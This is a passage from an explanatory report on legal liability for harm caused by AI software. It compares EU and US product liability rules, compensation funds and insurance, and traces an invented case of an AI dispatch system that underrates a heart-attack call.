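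A product claim may make causation easier to prove in one respect. In the earlier example of 30 callers wrongly refused an ambulance, all 30 could lose a negligence claim because dispatchers would have refused 20 of them anyway. In a product claim, the natural comparison is with the same software without the defect. If a defect caused the refusals, all 30 could argue that they would have been sent an ambulance had the software worked.

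### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. This "development risk" defence could decide many edge cases, and the result may depend on how narrowly a court defines the defect. If a model misjudges callers with one rare speech disorder, perhaps no test could have revealed that specific flaw. But the maker would struggle to use the defence if the court defined the defect as failure on unusual speech, because engineers have long known that learned models can fail this way.

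The relevant knowledge includes anything that emerges while the maker still controls the product. If researchers publish the flaw in March and the maker hasn't acted by June, the defence would probably fail for an injury that month. By August 2026, nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had chosen to keep the defence, according to Inside Privacy. Finland's draft left it out, so a person injured there could win a claim that would fail in Germany.

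Makers cannot use a contract to avoid liability under the directive, and national law cannot cap what they owe. A small software company can get a larger manufacturer that uses its code to agree not to pass the cost of a claim back to it, but the injured person can still claim against either company.

### Why most blackout losses fall outside

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property that people use only for work, any data they use for work, and pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

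If a defective AI controller blacked out a city, a dialysis patient hurt when the machine stopped could claim compensation. So could a household whose frozen food spoiled, since the new rules drop the old €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A restaurant could not claim for spoiled stock or lost sales, nor could a factory claim for a lost day's production. Spain's main employers' association put the cost of the April 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion, and most of the loss in a blackout like that would probably fall into these excluded categories.

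A claim over a blackout would also have to be about a defect in the software, because no defective electricity reaches the customer. Electricity does count as a product, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a grid operator strictly liable for a voltage surge that damaged household appliances.

### Which countries are ready

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late with theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished theirs by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. So at least these four countries were ready on 6 December.

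The Dutch and Slovak parliaments already had bills before them in the summer. Sweden's government did not propose its law until 15 October, according to Regeringskansliet's *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

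If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, people there can't normally use the directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on the old national law, and might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The original text also left out products first sold on 9 December 2026, because the old rules covered products first sold before that date and the new rules covered products sold after it. Reed Smith reports that a correction now applies the new rules to products sold after 8 December. Older software stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it.

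Northern Ireland will also implement the directive, but Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a 1987 law that covers "goods" and electricity but doesn't mention software separately.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped a patient suing a hospital, whereas the product directive mainly helps people suing a maker. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

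On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

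Kokalari's reply leaves out compensation. Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fines don't go to the people the company harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also incomplete, because from 9 December the maker of a defective AI product will be liable much as the maker of a charger is. The case for a new act is stronger for harm caused during testing. A company can avoid liability under the product directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover a model that damages a hospital's systems during an internal test.

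The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, listed Axel Voss, a centre-right German politician, among those who see gaps in the law.

### Product claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. They have often treated printed flight charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, but have refused to treat books as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones.

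Courts could decide either way on whether a triage score is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it consisted of information and recommendations. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the maker of a chatbot, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design.

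Strict liability has limits even when software counts as a product. Many states require a claimant who alleges a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a learned model, the claimant may have to hire experts to build or describe a safer version. Federal law can also block state claims over medical devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review, which usually leaves those claims open.

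The learned intermediary doctrine gives makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices another defence. A maker normally has to warn the users of its product, but under this doctrine it can meet that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. A triage company could argue that it told the hospital about its model's weakness with older patients, and that the clinicians were responsible for passing this on. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't necessarily defeat a claim that the design itself was defective.

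The learned intermediary doctrine makes sense only if someone actually exercises medical judgment. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts made an exception for mass vaccination because people queuing at a clinic had no doctor weighing their individual risks. Patients are in much the same position when software ranks them without review, or when a nurse has only seconds to approve a score. In the nurse's case, a court would have to look beyond the official procedure to how the review works in practice. Dispatch call-takers usually have no medical licence, so the doctrine may not apply to dispatch at all.

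### Two bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

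The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI. Developers would have to publish technical information about the model and its known limits to qualify, and they would lose protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill would in effect extend the learned intermediary doctrine from warnings to most other errors. Doctors would know more about their tools but could be liable for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

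Both bills went to committee. Each will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### One operator pays, up to a limit

Nuclear law sets in advance who pays for an accident, so no one has to establish fault. Under the main international conventions, a plant's operator is strictly liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and victims generally can't sue the supplier. The operator must carry insurance. Most countries cap the operator's liability, and the revised Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, sets a minimum of €700 million for it.

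A legislature could do the same for AI on the power grid. Injured customers would claim from the grid company without having to work out whether the model, a sensor or an engineer had failed. The company could then use its contracts to make suppliers share the cost.

A cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a blackout that does €10 billion of harm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is €10 million a year, but an operator whose liability is capped at €700 million can expect to pay only €700,000. A safety system that halves the risk for €2 million a year would cut society's expected loss by €5 million a year but the operator's expected payments by only €350,000, so the operator would save money by not installing it.

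The United States also makes reactor owners share liability for large nuclear accidents. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance, and if damages exceed that, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The pool works because two reactors are unlikely to fail together. A similar pool might not work for emergency call centres, because those that share an AI model could all need money at once.

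### The insurer pays first

Under a 2018 law in Britain, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system in which a named company is responsible for how each approved vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. Vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

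Under this design, the injured person doesn't have to argue technical questions with a software company. It also gives regulators one company to hold responsible and sets a human standard that triage regulators could copy. But it depends on knowing who was in control. A car's records can show whether it was driving itself. Control is harder to establish in triage, where a nurse may have looked at a score for two seconds before approving it. Patients may also never learn that software moved them down a queue, whereas a crash is obvious.

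### Funds that pay whoever made the mistake

A no-fault scheme could compensate that patient without anyone deciding whether the nurse or the software was to blame. Swedish healthcare providers must carry patient insurance, which pays for many injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided and some caused by faulty equipment. New Zealand's public scheme, in place since 1974, goes further. It covers most accidental injuries and largely bars lawsuits over them.

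After lawsuits had driven several companies out of vaccine production, the United States created a fund in the 1980s that compensates people whom a vaccine probably injured. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. A charge on each emergency call could similarly fund compensation for AI dispatch errors.

A fund limited to AI errors would still need someone to prove that the AI caused the harm. It would also treat two callers differently if one died because of a software error and the other because of a tired dispatcher's mistake. A fund that covered human errors too would avoid that problem and remove the bias against safer software. It would cost more because it would also pay for human errors that now go uncompensated.

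Such a fund could also make everyone less careful, since the money comes from a common pool. Charging more to centres and software companies with worse records would help, but a record of common mistakes is of little use in predicting rare disasters. The EU's product liability directive lets member states use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay, preferably without public money.

### What insurers exclude

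These arrangements all depend on someone being able to pay, and some insurers have started to withdraw cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts it could refuse to pay for harm caused by a language model that answers emergency calls, but still cover harm caused by an older model that only calculates a risk score.

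W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Cyber insurance may not fill the gap, because many policies exclude bodily injury and failures of public infrastructure. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has also required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country.

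Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, and some Lloyd's insurers began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools in 2025. The main difficulty is again that many systems can share the same fault, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims in a day.

Strict liability may leave an injured person with a good claim against a company that can't pay it. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, but they can't force insurers to offer it at a price a small software company can afford. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030, four years after the new rules begin.

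## One harmful decision traced through the liability rules

How much compensation a family recovers after a fatal AI error depends on which rules apply and which records survive. The case below and its figures are invented.

On an icy evening in 2029, a 61-year-old woman who is having a heart attack calls 911. She feels sick and exhausted and her jaw aches, but she has no chest pain. An AI system listens to the call and rates it low priority. The call-taker, who has nine callers waiting, accepts the rating after three seconds and tells her that help is coming. The ambulance takes 55 minutes, and the crew finds her dead.

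The agency bought the software in 2028 from its maker, which had built it on a language model that it rents from a larger company, the supplier. A cardiologist estimates that the woman would have had an 80% chance of surviving if a crew had reached her within ten minutes, and dispatch records show that one was free. The family can therefore prove that the delay probably killed her. In a state that doesn't compensate for a lost chance of survival, the claim would have failed against every defendant if the estimate had been 45%.

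### The call-taker and the agency

The call-taker's promise of help may give the agency a duty to this particular caller, if she would otherwise have asked a neighbour to drive her to hospital. A jury would then ask what a reasonable call-taker would have done with nine people waiting, and might well find the three seconds reasonable.

Some states also protect call-takers personally. *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 773.146* shields certified medical call-takers who give medical information in good faith according to an official protocol, unless they are grossly negligent or worse. Accepting a priority rating is arguably not "giving medical information", so the family's lawyers could dispute whether the shield applies. They probably wouldn't, because few call-takers could pay $1 million.

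The claim against the agency concerns what its managers left out. Suppose a nurse could ring back every caller whom the software rates as low priority. At $48 an hour, a five-minute call costs $4. If each call removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $5 million loss, the Hand formula gives:

*B = $4, and P × L = $5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $50*

If the nurse had time, the check would have cost $4 and prevented an expected loss of $50, so leaving it out was careless. On a busy night, five minutes on the phone might delay help for someone else, at an expected cost of, say, $100. The check would then cost $104, and the agency could reasonably skip it.

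A narrower check would avoid this objection. Suppose a tenth of the low-rated calls mention jaw pain, nausea or breathlessness, and those calls account for 80% of the risk. Each then has eight times the average risk, or 8 in 100,000, and the expected loss is $400 per call. Ringing back only those callers would be worth $104 per call even on a busy night, and the nurse would have rung this patient.

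Even a court that accepted all this could dismiss the claim if the agency has immunity, unless evidence such as an audit showed that managers knew the software often missed heart attacks without chest pain.

### The maker and the model supplier

To hold the maker liable, the family has to challenge the software's design in its complaint. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the Alabama case about a heart-screening program, shows the risk of leaving that claim out. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer avoided liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court also gave other reasons. The widow's complaint never alleged that the company designed its program negligently, and her own cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their 50s and blamed the clinic for using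 it on a 29-year-old.

The court did revive a fraud claim over the company's marketing, because there was evidence that the patient had relied on it. A similar claim would be hard to make here, since 911 callers don't see the dispatch software's marketing.

The family could argue that a fixed rule should have raised the priority of any adult with both jaw pain and nausea. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School warned in a report covered by Medical Brief that patients may struggle to propose a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the AI caused the harm. But the family's rule is simple enough for an expert to add to the software and test on the recorded call. The maker would reply that the rule would also send ambulances to people with toothache and a stomach bug, so the expert would have to test it on thousands of other calls too.

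The maker would also say that the call-taker made the decision. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, has used a similar defence in a lawsuit over its nH Predict algorithm. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that the insurer describes the tool as a guide and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. In the ambulance case, a record of the three-second approval would weaken this argument. If most approvals at the agency took three seconds, the maker would struggle to claim it had expected careful review.

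The supplier is harder to hold liable. American courts generally don't hold the seller of a non-defective component liable for the bad design of the finished product, unless the seller took a substantial part in designing it. The supplier would have a good defence if it only rented out a general model, but not if its engineers had helped write the triage instructions.

In Texas, both companies might escape liability. *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 771.053* extends the immunity for developers of 911 software to any "other entity involved in providing 9-1-1 service". The supplier could argue that this includes a company that rents out the underlying model.

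### How much the family recovers

Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault on the agency, including its call-taker, and 70% on the maker. The agency is immune. If each defendant owes only its own share, the family recovers:

*$1,000,000 × 70% = $700,000*

If the maker is liable for all the damages, the family recovers $1 million. States also differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an immune agency.

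| Rule | What the maker pays | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays its share, and the jury may count the immune agency | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Each defendant pays its share, but the jury may not count the agency | $1 million | Nothing |
| The maker is liable for the whole | $1 million | Nothing |
| The maker is immune too | Nothing | $1 million |

Under the first rule, the maker saves $100,000 for every ten percentage points of fault it can shift to the agency. The agency has little reason to resist, since it pays nothing either way.

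Juries do divide fault like this between a person and the maker of an automated system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case against Tesla over a crash in which a driver using Autopilot bent down to find a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the road, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to CBT News, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those figures imply total losses of about $129 million. The driver had already settled with the victims.

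The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and in February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The award may still shrink. In July three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to throw it out or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported. That limit would be about $128 million.

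Splitting the damages also affects who would pay for the nurse. The $5 million in the Hand formula represents society's whole loss when a patient dies, and a court awards the family much less. If the award is $1 million, the $4 call prevents $10 of expected damages. Even without immunity, an agency that owed 30% would save only $3 per call, less than the call costs, so it would rather do without the nurse. The maker would save $7, enough to cover the call, but it doesn't employ the nurses. The two could solve this by agreeing in their contract that the maker will fund the calls and the agency will make them.

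### The same call in Europe

In an EU country, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would make the maker of defective software liable for the family's entire loss, whatever the call-taker did. The maker would itself have to pursue any claim it has against the agency under national law. The patient's own fault can reduce the award, but describing a heart attack as an upset stomach would hardly count as fault.

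To prove a defect, the family could argue that people are entitled to expect dispatch software to recognise heart attacks without chest pain, because doctors have long known about them. That medical knowledge would also make it hard for the maker to claim that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

If the model was defective, the supplier would be liable too, unless it proved that the defect in the software came from the maker's design or instructions. For example, if the model had detected the jaw pain but the maker had instructed it to reserve high priority for patients with chest pain, only the maker would be liable. If both companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source models supplied outside commercial activity, so a maker that builds on one may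 have no other company to seek a contribution from.

A claim against the agency would still depend on fault and on national rules about public bodies.

### The records that decide it

| Record | What it could settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the call and the software's transcript | Whether the software misheard "jaw" or gave it too little weight | Agency and maker |
| The rating, and what the screen displayed | What the call-taker could have noticed | Agency and maker |
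| Time taken to approve this call and others | Whether human review was real | Agency |
| Versions of the software and model, with all instructions and settings | Whether an update or a setting changed the rating | Maker, supplier and agency |
| Earlier tests, audits and complaints | Who knew about the weakness, and when | Maker and agency |
| Positions of ambulances | Whether a crew could have arrived in time | Agency |

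The versions are the easiest of these to lose. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello advises hospitals to document exactly which model version and software package they use. With the right versions, an expert can replay the call, but a language model may answer differently each time, so one replay proves little. Suppose the expert replays the call 200 times on each version, and the version in use that night rates it as low priority 190 times, while the previous version does so 10 times. The update then almost certainly introduced the error. If the supplier has since withdrawn the model, nobody can run this test, so the maker's contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available.

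A replay can also help the maker. If the software rates the call as urgent when someone types in an accurate transcript, the fault may lie with the agency's telephone line. American investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Families can't assume that a company will find the evidence. In the Miami case, Tesla repeatedly denied having data from the seconds before the crash, until the victims' forensic expert recovered it. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla called this an honest mistake. Marquette Law School's account mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data, and the issue may have contributed to the punitive award.

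European courts can order a defendant to hand over existing files and to create new documents by compiling information it already holds, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the directive. The family could ask the maker for a table of how the same version had rated every caller who later turned out to have had a heart attack.

A greater problem is that the logs may be deleted before the family sues. Under the directive, a family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act requires deployers to keep their automatic logs for only six months, so the agency should preserve them whenever a patient dies after a low rating.

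### If the facts were different

Suppose first that the software had set the priority by itself. Its maker could no longer blame the call-taker, and a California court would not let the maker blame the AI's autonomy either. But the agency chose to let the software act alone, so a jury might shift some of the fault from the call-taker to the agency's managers. If the jury still put 30% of the fault on the agency, the family would recover no more than before.

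Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said health systems and leading AI laboratories are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He saw a possible sign of change in the malpractice insurance that Doctronic bought for its prescription-renewal software in Utah.

Suppose the maker had sold the software only for sorting non-medical calls, and the agency had extended the software's permissions to medical ones. A jury might put 80% of the fault on the agency. If the agency is immune and each defendant pays only its share, the family would recover $200,000, although the agency had behaved worse than in the original case.

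The maker might still be liable. In the Miami trial, the victims argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The family could similarly argue that the maker should have blocked the software from being used on medical calls instead of leaving a switch in the settings menu. In Europe, the agency might be treated as a manufacturer because it changed the software's purpose, and the family could then claim against it without proving that anyone there was careless.

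Finally, suppose the maker had warned the agency in writing that the software often missed heart attacks without chest pain. An American jury might raise the agency's share of the fault to 60%, which would cut the family's recovery to $400,000 if the agency stayed immune. But the warning would also prove that managers knew of the danger. If they had ignored it for months, the family could argue gross negligence, and if that argument succeeded, the agency would owe the other $600,000. In Europe the warning would protect the maker much less.

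### How jurors assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge a professional partly by whether the AI agreed. In the *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). For the brain bleed, 56.3% held the radiologist liable when there was no AI, 72.9% when an AI had spotted the bleed, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too.

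The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed after reading the scan once, when an AI had already flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice, and AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that the first reading was without the AI. Jurors were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

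In the invented case, the software and the call-taker made the same mistake, so jurors would probably be no harsher on the call-taker than if no AI had been used. They would be much harsher on a call-taker who dismissed a correct alarm. A call-taker who wanted to avoid blame would follow every alarm, even if most were false, as in the Copenhagen trial. An agency could reduce this pressure by recording the call-taker's own rating before the software's appears, and by tracking error rates that its lawyers can show to a jury.

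Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who gave standard care as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Rejecting unusual AI advice gave doctors no similar protection. If people judge dispatchers in the same way, fear of blame would push them towards AI advice that matches the protocol but would do less to discourage them from following advice that departs from it.

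These experiments measure what people say about written stories, without a trial or jury discussion, and none concerns a 911 call. They also don't show what professionals do when they fear a lawsuit. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI, in a study of American military hospitals by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber. Service members on active duty can't sue over their treatment there. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less intensive inpatient care, with no sign of worse outcomes. Liability seems to change how doctors work, and in this setting it led to extra care of little value. In dispatch, the equivalent would be unnecessary ambulance journeys.

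To relieve some of this pressure on doctors, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws protecting them from liability when they use AI as intended and it harms a patient, Bettelheim reports. Under its proposal, institutions that require staff to use a particular product would be liable for its errors, and AI companies would have to carry insurance. The association also objects to contracts that make customers cover an AI vendor's losses, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

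A similar rule for call-takers would be fair to those whose agency required them to use the software. It would not help the family if the agency was immune. It could also give call-takers less reason to question a doubtful rating, unless "using the software as intended" included checking its ratings.

### Responsibility according to the AI's role

Many countries have no rule for such cases. A World Health Organization survey published in 2025 found that only four of 50 member states in its European region had liability standards for harm caused by AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). A proposal in *Nature* in July 2026 would make users less responsible for a decision the more the AI contributed to it. This would benefit the call-taker, who had seconds to judge a rating produced by somebody else's software.

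The difficulty is measuring the role. On paper the software only advised, so its role was small, but in practice it settled the matter. An agency could estimate its influence by comparing similar calls with and without the software. Suppose call-takers rate 20% of such calls as low priority when they work alone, and 90% when the software suggests it. The software's share of the low ratings would be:

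*(90% − 20%) ÷ 90% = 78%*

The AI's measured role describes a group of calls, and can't show whether this call-taker would have sent an ambulance that night. It also rises with workload, because busy staff accept more of the AI's suggestions. An agency that overworked its call-takers would therefore increase the AI's measured role and reduce its own responsibility.

A system can also play a large part in a harmful decision without its maker being seriously at fault. An implanted defibrillator makes the whole decision to deliver a shock, but its maker may have done nothing wrong when a patient dies. In the version of the case where the agency extended the software's permissions, the software played a larger part than its maker had intended, and most of the blame belonged to the agency. Even if the 78% figure were reliable, a court would still have to divide that share among the maker, the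 supplier and the managers who switched the software on.

If payment depended on the software's role, makers and agencies would also have a reason to disguise that role. A maker could add an approval button to make its product look advisory, and an agency could remove the button to make it look autonomous. Courts would have to go by how staff actually used the software, which would require the same records of approval times and software versions as an ordinary lawsuit.
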